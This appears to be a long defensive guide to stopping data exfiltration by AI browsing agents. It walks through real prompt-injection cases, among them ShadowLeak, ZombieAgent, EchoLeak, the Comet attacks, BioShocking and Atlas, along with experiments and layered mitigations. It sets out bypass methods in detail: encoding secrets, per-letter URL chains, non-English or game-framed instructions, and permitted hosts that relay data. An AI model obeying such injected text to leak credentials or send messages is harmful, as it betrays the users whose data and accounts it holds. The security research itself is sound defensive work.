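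### Lists of permitted destinations

A destination allow-list filters requests only by where they are going, so encoding or splitting the secret makes no difference. In Lan and colleagues' test, a list of four domains blocked all 30 attempts.

The attacker's domain in that test was plainly not on the list. In released products, researchers have instead found permitted sites that would pass data on to them. Willison's weblog records four such cases:

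| Product and date of the post | Permitted destination | How an attacker could receive data there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Anthropic's API | The agent uploads files with the attacker's API key |
| Superhuman's mail assistant, January 2026 | Google Docs, for images | Google Forms, on the same domain, saves data from an image address |
| Google's Antigravity, November 2025 | webhook.site | Anyone can create an address there that logs requests |
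| Salesforce's Agentforce, September 2025 | A domain whose registration had expired | Anyone could register it, and the researchers did |

Before adding a site to the list, the builder has to check whether a stranger could read anything the agent sends there, even if the site belongs to a reputable company such as Anthropic or Google. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the same route through Anthropic's file service. A credential broker that overwrites the agent's key would have blocked this route, because the files would have gone to the user's own account.

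Redirects are another weakness, because many legitimate sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that if a harness checks only the first domain, an attacker can route the agent through a trusted site to a hostile one. A harness can prevent this by checking every redirect against the list. Docker's fetch tool also removes the credential headers its operator has set whenever a redirect leads to a different host.

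OpenAI's other objection is harder to answer. People visit far more sites than anyone can list, so a strict allow-list would produce constant warnings. An allow-list suits the assistant's mail and search services, which use a few fixed hosts, but it can't cover suppliers the assistant hasn't found yet.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

OpenAI now judges individual URLs instead of whole sites. It made this change in stages, and two attacks by the security company Radware show why the earlier rules were too weak.

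Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads many sources and writes a report. Radware sent a message with hidden instructions to a test mailbox. When the user later asked for research on the day's mail, the agent took an employee's name and address from another message and sent them to Radware's server in a URL. The request came from OpenAI's machines, so the victim's company couldn't have seen or blocked it.

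At first, the agent treated the URL as suspicious and would not put plain personal data in it. The attack became reliable once the instructions had the model encode the data. Radware believes that the software below the model then received only what looked like a harmless string. Radware found no limit on which sites the agent could contact. It reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

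OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering URLs, so it could open links only exactly as it had received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this rule. The attacker supplies one link for each letter and digit, and the agent opens them in the order that spells out the private data. The attacker can then read the data from the server's log, even though no single URL contains anything private. Because requests can arrive out of order, Radware made a separate set of 36 links for each position in the text.

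Radware reported this in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a public index or the user supplied it.

### How OpenAI's public-URL check works

OpenAI described the check in January 2026, in a post and a technical paper. It works like this:

1. OpenAI's crawler visits public pages and records their URLs, much as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
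2. The agent proposes to load something automatically, such as an article or an image.
3. OpenAI's software looks for that exact URL in the crawler's index. A URL that the user typed also counts as safe for the rest of the chat, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.
4. If the URL is in the index, the agent loads it without asking.
5. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the URL and explains that it may contain information from the conversation.

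A URL that the crawler found without seeing the conversation is very unlikely to contain the user's data. Checking URLs against the crawler's index also prevents most abuse of redirects, because a trusted site's forwarding link with stolen data in it would be new and so wouldn't be in the index.

The agent's choice of which indexed URL to visit can still leak data. If the attacker has N pages in the index, each visit can convey up to log₂ N bits. With 36 pages, that is about 5.2 bits, enough for one letter or digit. A six-digit login code takes six visits with ten pages, or two visits with 1,000 pages. Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, described this leak in 2023 and reports that OpenAI's paper acknowledges it. The attacker has to get the pages indexed first, but the owner of a medium-sized blog probably has 36 indexed pages already.

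Rehberger suggests caching pages for a few minutes or refusing to open the same URL twice in a session. Either measure would hinder an attacker who reuses one link per letter, but not Radware's version, which has separate links for each position, if the crawler had indexed them all. A cap on page loads is more general, because k visits among N pages can reveal at most about k log₂ N bits, ignoring timing. Five visits among 1,000 pages can reveal about 50 bits, which is enough for a telephone number but not for a random 128-bit key.

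OpenAI promises only that the check stops quiet leaks through the URL. The check does not make a page's content trustworthy, remove harmful instructions, or stop a site from manipulating the user. It also can't protect text that the agent types into a form or an email, since that text travels outside the URL.

### Similar rules in Chrome and Claude

Chrome has a similar deterministic check. Parker explains that a URL written by the model could contain private data, so Chrome allows only those that are known and public. When a page itself moves the browser to a new origin, Chrome relies on its critic model instead.

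Anthropic's rule needs no crawler. According to its *Web fetch tool*, Claude could open only URLs that had already appeared in the conversation, in the user's messages, the results of certain tools, or pages it had searched for or fetched. This prevents the model from building a URL that contains private data. However, many applications paste mail or documents into what the model receives as the user's message, and Willison pointed out that a stranger's links would then count as the user's.

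The rule also accepted links from hostile pages. In July, Willison (2026) reported an attack by Ayush Paul, who built a site of nested links and told Claude to navigate it letter by letter. By following the links, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, which it remembered from earlier chats. In response, Anthropic stopped the tool from following links it finds in fetched pages. ZombieAgent had used nearly the same method on ChatGPT ten months earlier.

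The strictest option is to make no live requests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode reads only cached pages, so browsing sends nothing outside OpenAI's network. This leaves the attacker with no log to read. However, pages may be out of date or missing, and Deep Research and agent mode are unavailable. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that data may still leave through connected apps, and that the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

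### The Framing Gap experiment

These rules would matter less if models reliably refused to send secrets. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested whether models refuse when an attacker rewords a request without changing its effect.

In one experiment, an agent received an invented session token, with instructions to send it only to one trusted host and never reveal it to the user. The agent then had to summarise a web page, choosing once whether to reply or post data to an address. The posting tool only recorded what the agent tried to send. Each trial paired a clean page with a hostile one, and the attack succeeded if the agent leaked the token only with the hostile page.

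Ten of the attacks were openly worded or used familiar tricks such as hidden text and false urgency. Another set disguised the same leak as routine data handling. Some pages described the token as a checksum or configuration value that the request needed, and others gave the attacker's host a name similar to the trusted host's.

| Model | Ten familiar attacks | Reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
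| GPT-4o mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 27.5% |

GPT-4o resisted all 200 familiar attacks, but it leaked the token every time the page called the token a checksum or a configuration value. The average leak rate is lower because other wordings worked less often and because the average includes one plain request. The most effective wording also depends on the model. Calling the token a configuration value never worked on GPT-4o mini.

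Rahman and Kim then wrote five versions of the checksum page and tried each ten times on GPT-4o. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who picks three of the five at random has a 96% chance of including one that works, but only an attacker who already has a good idea to rephrase can expect such odds. Five versions of the configuration page averaged only 14%, and 13 pages built around new ideas failed in all 130 trials.

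The instruction to keep the token confidential made little difference. GPT-4o leaked the token in 31.9% of reworded attacks with the instruction and 38.1% without it. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model mistook the attacker's step for part of the task, rather than overcoming any reluctance. An instruction that forbade sending the token "in any form" stopped all 120 attacks, but when they removed that phrase and kept a list of specific forbidden acts, 39 of 80 attacks succeeded.

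A separate copy of GPT-4o mini, asked only whether a page was trying to extract a secret, flagged all 80 reworded pages and no clean ones. Its prompt described exactly this kind of attack, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar attacks. The ChatGPT product also resisted all 48 valid attempts, although Rahman and Kim couldn't tell which of its protections was responsible.

### Which defences stopped the leak

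Rahman and Kim tested two filters on GPT-4o's outgoing requests. One searched for the exact token, and the other undid common encodings before searching for it. The table gives the share of attempts that leaked the token.

| How the page asked for the token | No filter | Exact matching | Normalising filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| With spaces between characters | 25% | 25% | 0% |
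| With hyphens between characters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ROT13 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The normalising filter missed it because it wasn't programmed to decode ROT13. Adding that would be easy, but the attacker could then switch to another encoding. Nothing leaked through two other encodings that the filter didn't cover, but only because the model failed to produce the output specified in the page's instructions.

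The remaining defences ran on an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, with different software, so its results aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| Defence | Reworded attacks | Encodings unknown to the normalising filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 0% |
| Page in a separate input channel | 38.8% | 6.7% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% | 16.7% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% | 0% |
| Planner/reader split | 0% | 0% |

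Rahman and Kim checked that SecAlign's training against injected instructions worked in their setup. The ordinary model followed a standard injection 20 times out of 20, while the SecAlign model never did. The training therefore worked on the attacks it was made for, but it didn't carry over to a tool-using agent with a secret. The table doesn't show that SecAlign or a separate channel is worse than no defence, because each figure comes from one run, and two identical runs on GPT-4o gave 64 and 51 leaks out of 160.

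The zeros for the last two defences follow from their design. A leak here means the token went to any host except the trusted one, and the allow-list blocks those requests. In the planner/reader split, the model that reads the page never has the token. The split agent still produced a usable summary for nine of ten clean pages, but summarising is an easy case because the plan doesn't depend on the page's contents.

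The experiment also assumes that the trusted host is safe. In the Claude Cowork and Superhuman cases, data left through the permitted host, so an allow-list in real use can have a leak rate above 0%. The agent made only one decision per trial, so the experiment doesn't cover attacks that split the token over several requests or try again after a refusal. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the open models have at most nine billion parameters, so current models may leak less often. The filters should still be weak, though, because a more capable model can produce more encodings.

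### Rules for the glassware assistant

The glassware firm has no crawler, but its paid search service is a rough substitute. The service built its index without access to the firm's mail, so a URL in its results is unlikely to contain text from it. The harness can keep a list of URLs that the user typed or the search service returned, and load only exact matches. This list belongs in the harness's code rather than in the prompt.

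The assistant also needs to follow links, for example from a supplier's home page to its price list. This is reasonably safe while the model's context contains nothing private. Once the assistant has opened the mailbox, the harness should refuse to follow links found on pages and allow only a few more page loads. The same rules have to cover clicks and forms in the browser, or an attacker could use a hostile page to direct the assistant to those instead.

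An allow-list with one host is enough for the mail service, with the broker supplying the token. Drafts should be plain text so that opening one can't load an image. The harness should also scan requests to suppliers' sites for the exact search key and mailbox token. The scan takes very little compute, and neither value should appear there, so a match is a good reason to stop the task and replace the key.

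## Putting the layers together

The glassware firm now has an address check, an isolated browser, a credential broker, a page classifier and rules on outgoing URLs, and a person approves each message. Each of these lets some attacks through, so the firm relies on the combination. Combining the layers helps more if they fail for different reasons and don't interfere with each other.

### One hostile page, with every layer in place

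Suppose a supplier's price list contains five attacks. One is an instruction, in hidden white text, for AI readers to rank the supplier first. A visible paragraph, worded like an ordering procedure, contains three more: a discount link that redirects to the metadata service, an instruction to put last year's price in the URL of a new request, and an instruction to mail a copy of the old quotation. The fifth is a false price for the beakers.

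The classifier would probably flag this page, and the harness would then drop it. The table covers the worse case, in which the classifier fails to flag it and the model follows every instruction it reads.

| What the page attempts | What lets it through | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the supplier first | The classifier missed the page | Cleaning deletes the white text |
| Reach the metadata service through a redirect | The link rule allows links until the mailbox is open, and the first address is public | The proxy checks the redirect and refuses it |
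| Put last year's price in a URL | The address is public, and a price doesn't look like a key | The URL isn't on the list, and the mailbox is now open |
| Mail the old quotation to the supplier | The request goes to the firm's own mail service | The broker permits only a draft, and the user checks the recipient |
| Give a false price | Every layer | Nothing |

Even if the redirect got past the proxy, the metadata service on the browser's machine is turned off. The mailed quotation has weaker protection, because the user makes the final decision and may send the draft without reading the address. No layer checks whether a price is correct, so an employee has to confirm it before ordering.

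### Which layers matter for which threat

In the next table, "stops" means a fixed rule prevents the threat wherever the layer applies, if the firm has set it up correctly. "Harder" means some attempts will get through, and a dash means the layer is irrelevant.

| Layer | Request to an internal address | Theft of a key | Private mail sent out | Unwanted action in an account | False price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
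| Address check in the fetch tool | Stops, for that tool | – | – | – | – |
| Proxy and firewall around browser and shell | Stops | Harder | Harder | – | – |
| Redaction | – | Harder | – | – | – |
| Credential broker | – | Stops | Harder | Harder | – |
| Cleaning, classifier and trained model | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder | – |
| Planner that never reads pages | Harder | Stops | Stops, if the user names the recipient | Stops, if the user supplies the details | – |
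| List of exact URLs | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder | – |
| Destination allow-list | Harder | Stops, if no listed site passes data on | Stops, if no listed site passes data on | Harder | Harder |
| User approval | – | – | Harder | Harder | – |

The guards that read pages help against four of the five threats but stop none of them, while the address check helps against only one threat but stops it. A builder is therefore better off checking each column for at least one layer that stops the threat than counting the entries in each row.

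The glassware assistant can't use a destination allow-list for its suppliers, and it uses the same model to read pages and to plan. Its protection against leaking mail therefore consists of several defenses marked "harder", and how well they work together depends on how often the same attack gets past more than one of them.

### When misses multiply

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share that passes all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

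Suppose half of each layer's misses share one cause, such as a polite wording that no layer detects. These attacks make up 5% of the total, and they pass every layer. Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining ones, and about 0.015% of those pass all three layers. In total, just over 5% of attacks get through, fifty times the 0.1% expected if the layers' misses were independent.

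For n layers that each miss a share m of attacks, where a share c of all attacks passes every layer for the common reason, the total that gets through is

c + (1 − c) × ((m − c) / (1 − c))ⁿ.

Adding layers of the same kind shrinks only the second term, so a fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the total at 5%. An unrelated layer that misses 40% of attacks would cut the total to 2%. A mediocre layer of a different kind can therefore reduce the total more than a strong one of the same kind.

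These percentages are invented and describe a fixed mix of attacks. An attacker who discovers the common cause will use it every time, and the success rate will then approach 100%. Even in the better case, where each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Two language models that read the same text are likely to fail together, because wording that works on one may work on the other. Nasr and colleagues found that even combining several classifiers didn't solve this. Their failures only partly overlap, though, since a model that follows an injection can often still flag the page when prompted separately.

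A classifier and a firewall fail for different reasons. An attacker can reword a page to get it past the classifier, but rewording doesn't change the address of a connection. A critic like the one in Chrome, which Chrome for Developers also recommends to other builders, shares some of the planner's weaknesses. It typically doesn't read the untrusted text, so it avoids some of the planner's failures, but both can still accept an action based on a false price.

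Defenses written in ordinary code can also fail for the same reason. If the fetch tool and the proxy use the same list of blocked ranges, both miss any IPv6 notation the list leaves out. A log filter and an outgoing scan that use the same patterns both miss a key those patterns don't match. A single flaw in a machine's operating system can compromise two containers running on it.

### Hermes Agent's protections and their gaps

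Hermes Agent is an open-source personal agent from the AI company Nous Research. It can run shell commands, browse the web and take requests through messaging apps. Nous Research's *Security*, the main guide to the agent's protections, lists eight layers and is unusually open about what they leave out. The table covers the protections that matter most for browsing.

| Protection | What it covers | What it leaves out | What weakens it |
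|---|---|---|---|
| Address check | Page extraction, image and video downloads, some browser set-ups | Shell commands, and a local browser if the shell is also local | A setting that allows private URLs |
| Metadata block | The same tools, and the local browser | Shell commands, and a browser page that redirects to the service | No documented setting |
| Redaction | Tool output and logs | Secrets that match no pattern | A setting that turns it off |
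| Context-file scan | Files of project instructions, such as AGENTS.md | Web pages | No documented setting |
| Approval of dangerous commands | Shell commands that match a list of patterns | Commands in containers and cloud sandboxes | "YOLO" mode, or turning approvals off |

The address check for web tools takes most of the precautions a builder would want. It refuses a request when the DNS lookup fails, and it checks every redirect again. Nous Research lets the local browser open private pages, reasoning that it can reach nothing the terminal can't. That is true, but it leaves the browser no better protected than the unguarded terminal.

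The browser's block on the cloud metadata address checks only URLs that the agent writes, so a script that assembles the address at runtime or a public page that redirects to it can get past the check. Nous Research therefore advises users on cloud machines to require IMDSv2 with a hop limit of one, or to add a firewall rule.

The context-file scan checks for hidden comments, attempts to read credentials, and phrases such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. A match blocks a project's file. The user's own SOUL.md, which describes the agent's identity, normally loads with a warning instead, because blocking it would lock the user out if the file quoted an attack as an example. Nous Research acknowledges that the patterns don't detect intent.

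Redaction has had a less steady history. On 28 April, the maintainer teknium1 turned it off by default for new installations (*feat(security): make secret redaction off by default*, 2026). The project's bug-report forms asked users to upload their logs to public sites, and a contributor soon warned that these uploads had included credentials. The project added redaction at upload on 3 May, and Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.13.0 (v2026.5.7)* (2026) turned redaction back on by default on 7 May. The agent reads the setting only at startup so that a command from the model can't turn redaction off mid-session, according to Nous Research's comment in the code.

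Hermes also has an optional credential broker. According to Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, it keeps the real keys outside the Docker sandbox, refuses hosts that aren't on a list, and checks each address at the moment of connection, which stops DNS rebinding. It is off by default and works only with Docker. Like other proxies, it misses raw connections and private data sent to permitted hosts. It also has two gaps of its own:

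- Amazon's cloud keys stay in the sandbox, because Amazon's services need signed requests and the proxy can't sign them.
- The documented list of blocked ranges has no entry for NAT64 or 6to4, two of the IPv6 notations that got past Pydantic AI's check.

If the broker is enabled but not running, Hermes does not start the sandbox. One setting overrides this and starts the sandbox with the real keys and a direct connection.

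### Is the operating system the only boundary?

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* states that "The only security boundary against an adversarial LLM is the operating system." It treats approval prompts, redaction, pattern scanners and tool allow-lists as heuristics, because they judge text that an attacker may have influenced. The argument is strong for shell commands, because there are endless ways to write the same action and a list of dangerous commands can never be complete.

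The policy describes two kinds of isolation. A user can run only the shell and file tools in a container, which protects the host from destructive commands but leaves MCP servers, plugins and skills outside. Or the user can run the whole agent in a sandbox. Nous Research supports only the second for agents that read the open web or incoming mail. A default installation that browses the web is therefore unsupported, because it runs commands directly on the user's machine.

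Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* is more reassuring. It says the default settings provide most of the protection, and recommends that anyone who wants containment run shell commands in a container. Someone who read only this guide would not learn that an agent on the open web needs the larger sandbox.

The documents also differ on where the tool that runs the model's scripts executes. According to the policy, it runs on the host even when the shell is in a container, while Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Configuration* describes it as running inside the container under Docker. The behaviour may have changed between versions, so a team should test its own installation.

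The policy's treatment of heuristics also determines what the project counts as a vulnerability. Bypassing Skills Guard, which scans add-on packages for injection patterns, does not count. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2509* (2026) still lists an injection flaw in Skills Guard, with a severity of 7.3 out of 10, or 5.5 on a newer scale.

On Chrome for Developers, Google agrees that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, but it takes a different approach for agents in Chrome and recommends combining fixed limits with classifiers and critics. The fixed limits include a cap on how much text a tool may return, since a longer response gives an attacker more room. Agents should also assume that a tool changes something unless its description says otherwise.

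Much of the difference comes from what the products do. A browser agent acts inside the user's accounts, and the operating system can't distinguish a purchase the user wanted from one that a hostile page suggested, because both are requests from the same browser to the same shop. Chrome's origin limits, critic and confirmations address that problem, though some depend on a model's judgement. Hermes has the same problem when it holds a mailbox token, and a sandbox around the whole agent wouldn't stop it forwarding mail through a permitted mail service.

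The claim that nothing inside the agent's process can contain the model is also too broad. It holds for Hermes, which has a shell and loads plugins into its own process, so a misled model has ways around the checks there. But a model that can only request pages through a fetch tool can't run code, so a correct address check in the harness does contain its requests. Rules are better distinguished by whether the model can get around them and whether they depend on guessing what text means.

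### Layers that get in each other's way

Hermes doesn't ask for approval before running dangerous commands in Docker, because the container protects the host. However, if the user gives the container access to a folder on the host, a command can delete that folder without a prompt. Hermes also doesn't ask before a command tries to upload a credential file. The cautious configuration in Nous Research's guide combines Docker with manual approval of every flagged command, but Hermes skips that approval for shell commands in Docker. It still enforces rules the user writes to forbid particular commands, so the most important prohibitions belong in those rules.

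By default, Hermes also keeps one container for all sessions, so files that a hostile page caused the agent to save can still be there during the next task. Nous Research offers a setting that gives each session a fresh container.

Exceptions for private networks can undo an address check. Some proxy programs answer every DNS lookup with an address in 198.18.0.0/15 and work out the real destination later, so Hermes's check rejects every page. A user could get around this by allowing all private URLs, but that would open the home network to every web tool. Nous Research provides a narrower exception for the proxy's own range, which ignores any entry that overlaps with ordinary private networks. Even with this exception, the proxy determines the final destination, as happened when a proxy setting undid OpenClaw's address pinning.

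A cloud browser has a similar exception. The user may have chosen it to keep web pages off the local network, but by default Hermes opens private addresses in a second browser on the machine where Hermes runs. On a server, the second browser can reach programs that accept only local connections. Nous Research documents a setting that turns this off.

Redaction can hide evidence. If a log shows only a blank, investigators can't tell which key leaked or whether two entries involve the same key. *redact* (2026), a package for programs that send system logs to a model, masks the value but keeps its name, so a reader can still see that a password changed. A harness could also log a keyed hash of each secret, a code that is the same whenever that secret appears but can't be turned back into it. Hermes's change of 3 May instead left the logs on disk unaltered, which preserves the evidence but leaves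 the secrets in the logs.

A filter can also damage the agent's work. In *Cursor Cloud is redacting environment variable values found in code*, a user reports that the coding agent Cursor replaced existing code that matched the value of an environment variable, even though the value was a common one and not a real secret. This is a single report, but any filter that searches for exact values could have the same fault when a value is short or ordinary.

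A simpler logging mistake is to monitor the wrong file. The Hermes broker creates an empty file called audit.log for a future version and writes its records to another file. Monitoring software that watched audit.log would report no activity during an attack. Nous Research warns users about this.

The order of the layers also matters. If the glassware harness encoded a page in Base64 before the classifier ran, the classifier would have no readable text to classify. The scan for outgoing keys has to come before the broker, or every legitimate search request would set off an alarm.

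### An order of adoption for a small team

A small team can't build everything at once. Nous Research considers the most important decision to be matching the isolation to the trustworthiness of what the agent reads. The layer table points the same way, since the fixed limits stop the most serious losses and the detectors don't. For an agent like the glassware assistant, this order makes sense:

1. Remove access that the task doesn't need. An assistant that only compares prices can do without a shell and a mailbox, and removing them costs nothing.
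2. Isolate the browser and any shell from the firm's network and the metadata service, and force their traffic through a proxy that checks addresses. Log each destination from the first day.
3. Move the keys into the harness or a broker, and let the mailbox token create drafts but not send them.
4. Restrict which URLs the agent may open once it has read private data.
5. Require approval for anything the user can't undo, and have the harness write the request from the tool call.
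6. Clean the pages and add a classifier. These come last because an attacker can get past them, although a team with a ready-made classifier might add it sooner.

The fourth step needs the most custom code, so a team may be tempted to skip it. If it does, the agent should not have access to both the mailbox and the open web in the same session.

A team that installs a finished agent has fewer choices but can follow the same order. With Hermes, it would run the whole agent in the project's own Docker image or in OpenShell, an Nvidia sandbox that can also restrict network access and keep keys off the sandbox's disk. It would share as few folders as possible with the container and write its own rules against the most dangerous commands. It should list every setting that disables a layer and check the list after each update. A team that installed Hermes in early May 2026 with the default settings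 would have had no redaction, and would not have learned this from the documentation from a month earlier.

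## How layered protections have failed in released products

Since 2025, researchers have attacked several released assistants and browser agents and explained how they got past each protection. The cases below are demonstrations, not crimes, and some of the researchers sell defences or build rival products. Still, the cases show how an attacker can work through a finished product one layer at a time, which tests of a single defence can't show.

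### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak that material by sending an employee one email. The flaw is called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe it as the first known prompt injection to take data out of an AI product in real use.

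The email does nothing until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The email's instructions then make Copilot put the most sensitive details it has into a web address in its answer. Three protections should have prevented this:

| Protection | Purpose | How the attack passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Flag mail that gives orders to an AI | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
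| Link removal | Delete outside links from the answer | The filter knew the usual Markdown link but not a second format, which lists the address separately below the text |
| Content-security policy, a list of sites that a page may load content from | Block images from unknown sites | The list included a Microsoft Teams domain that would pass a request on to any address |

The employee would have had to click a link, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image in the overlooked format instead, which the employee's software loaded automatically. They also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen a broken image at most. Reddy and Gujral say the Teams service fetches pages for previews, while Willison (2025) calls it an open redirect. In either case, the first request went to an address that the policy allowed.

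These three protections fail for different reasons, but Aim Security worked through them in order. It got past the classifier and the link filter, then studied the policy's list and explored a route through SharePoint before finding the one through Teams.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence of real attacks. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips that link format and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options that keep outside mail away from Copilot in some situations. These fixed rules address how the email got in and what it contained.

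A year later, the security company Varonis got data out of the same product with a different attack, which it named SearchLeak. The instruction was in a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, which the victim had to click once. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the other two flaws in the chain were a timing error in the code that cleans Copilot's HTML and request forgery through Bing. Like Teams in EchoLeak, Bing was a Microsoft service that the content-security policy trusted and that would contact an attacker's address. Microsoft has patched this flaw too. Its severity is unclear, since TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports a rating of 10 out of 10, while The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives 6.5 from Microsoft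 and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database.

### Perplexity's Comet

Brave, which is building its own browsing agent, attacked Comet in July 2025 with a comment on Reddit. Chaikin and Sahib describe the attack in *Agentic Browser Security*. They hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in the comment, then clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. Comet gave the comment to its model without separating it from the user's request. The agent looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page, then requested a login code at a variant spelling of Perplexity's web address. The browser treats that spelling as a different site, so the user's existing login didn't apply there. The agent then read the code in the user's open Gmail account and posted the email address and code in a reply on Reddit.

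An attacker could have taken over the Perplexity account with those two items. The attacker also didn't need a server to receive them. Reddit was the site the user had asked about, so even a strict list of permitted destinations would probably have included it.

Perplexity's first fix took two days, and Brave found it incomplete a day later. A second fix seemed to work on 13 August, but after publishing the attack, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed the vulnerability. In October, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that they had got instructions into Comet by writing them in an image in faint blue on yellow, which a person can barely see. When the user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet extracted the words and passed them to the model, so a filter that cleans only page text would have missed them.

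The CometJacking attack put its instructions in a link. Comet accepts questions through the address bar, and *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* (Gispan, 2025) shows that an attacker could write a question into a link and get the user to open it. The agent then drew on its memory of the user's mail and calendar. Perplexity kept that memory separate from page content and checked outgoing data for sensitive material, but the check missed data that the agent had first encoded in Base64. In the demonstration, the researchers took emails and calendar invitations.

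Perplexity replied that it could find no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". Gispan's employer, LayerX, sells browser security. According to TechIntelPro's *LayerX Pioneers Enterprise Security for Perplexity’s Comet AI Browser* (2025), LayerX announced support for Comet five weeks before it sent Perplexity the report. This commercial interest is a reason to discount the claim in Gispan's article of a fundamental shift in browser security, but not the demonstration, because the disputed impact depends on whether private mail left the browser.

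*PerplexedBrowser*, from Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells agent security, describes an attack on Comet through a calendar invitation. The invitation contained ordinary details of a job interview, followed by many blank lines and then text that imitated a button and the format Comet uses for its internal reminders. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent went to the attacker's website instead. The instructions there were in Hebrew, to avoid filters, and presented a search of the user's own folders as a treasure hunt. The agent opened a file of credentials and put its contents into a URL. In one run, Comet warned the user after the data had been sent. In another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning.

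Perplexity rated this critical and changed the browser's code so that the agent can't open addresses that begin with file://, whatever the model decides. It also made the agent ask for confirmation more often. The ban was the right kind of repair, but it took several attempts:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Zenity reports the attack |
| 23 January 2026 | Perplexity ships the ban |
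| 27 January | Zenity gets past it with a prefix that shows a page's source code |
| 11 February | Perplexity ships a second version |
| 13 February | Zenity confirms that the second version works |
| Later, undated | Zenity gets past the ban again by adding the ending of a document's filename |

The last entry comes from Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, which doesn't say whether Perplexity has closed that gap. Both bypasses worked because the code checked for only one way of writing a forbidden address. The address check for fetch tools instead refuses every scheme except http and https. It would have refused the source-code prefix even if nobody had anticipated it, and the ending wouldn't have mattered because a parser separates the scheme from the rest of the URL.

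### BioShocking

In June 2026, LayerX published an attack that worked on six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The attack began when the user asked the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent had learned to give them, the next step was to open another page on the same site and copy its text. That page redirected to the user's private work repository on GitHub, and LayerX reports that every agent copied the SSH login details and handed them over to solve the puzzle.

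The file was a harmless stand-in, and LayerX doesn't say how often the attack worked. The protection it defeated was mostly the models' own training. LayerX concludes that an agent drops its safety rules when it treats its task as a game. Zenity's treasure hunt fits that explanation, though neither company compared the game with an ordinary request for the same file. A fixed rule could have helped, though it wouldn't have fully solved the problem. LayerX recommends requiring confirmation before an agent reads from a logged-in account. A list of allowed sites for each task, like Chrome's, would have stopped the agent from opening GitHub while solving a puzzle.

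According to LayerX, Atlas has been fixed, Anthropic attempted a patch that failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply. Infosecurity Magazine repeated this account in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and had asked the vendors for theirs.

### ChatGPT Atlas and the order it couldn't place

Zenity considers Atlas the best protected of the agentic browsers it has tested, and at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 it showed how it had got past those protections. The text entered through a comment under a popular post on X. A user asked Atlas to sign up for the newsletter mentioned in the thread, and the comment led the agent to a site that presented the attacker's steps as part of signing up. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes four protections on the way to the user's WhatsApp account:

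| Protection | How the attack passed it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for malicious pages | It judged one screenful at a time, so the researchers spread the text over a long page |
| A classifier for injected instructions | It worked best in English, so they wrote in Hebrew |
| A check on sensitive sites | It stopped the agent from going to WhatsApp, but not from acting in a tab that was already there |
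| An instruction to ask before sending messages | The page presented the site as a test environment and gave the user's consent in advance |

The researchers discovered the first weakness by accident, when the attack worked better on a laptop than on a larger screen. Atlas then sent a phishing message to every contact, even though its interface marked WhatsApp as sensitive throughout.

The four protections came close to sharing a cause of failure. All of them depended on a model's judgement, and a story that made the attacker's steps look like the user's own request weakened several of them at once.

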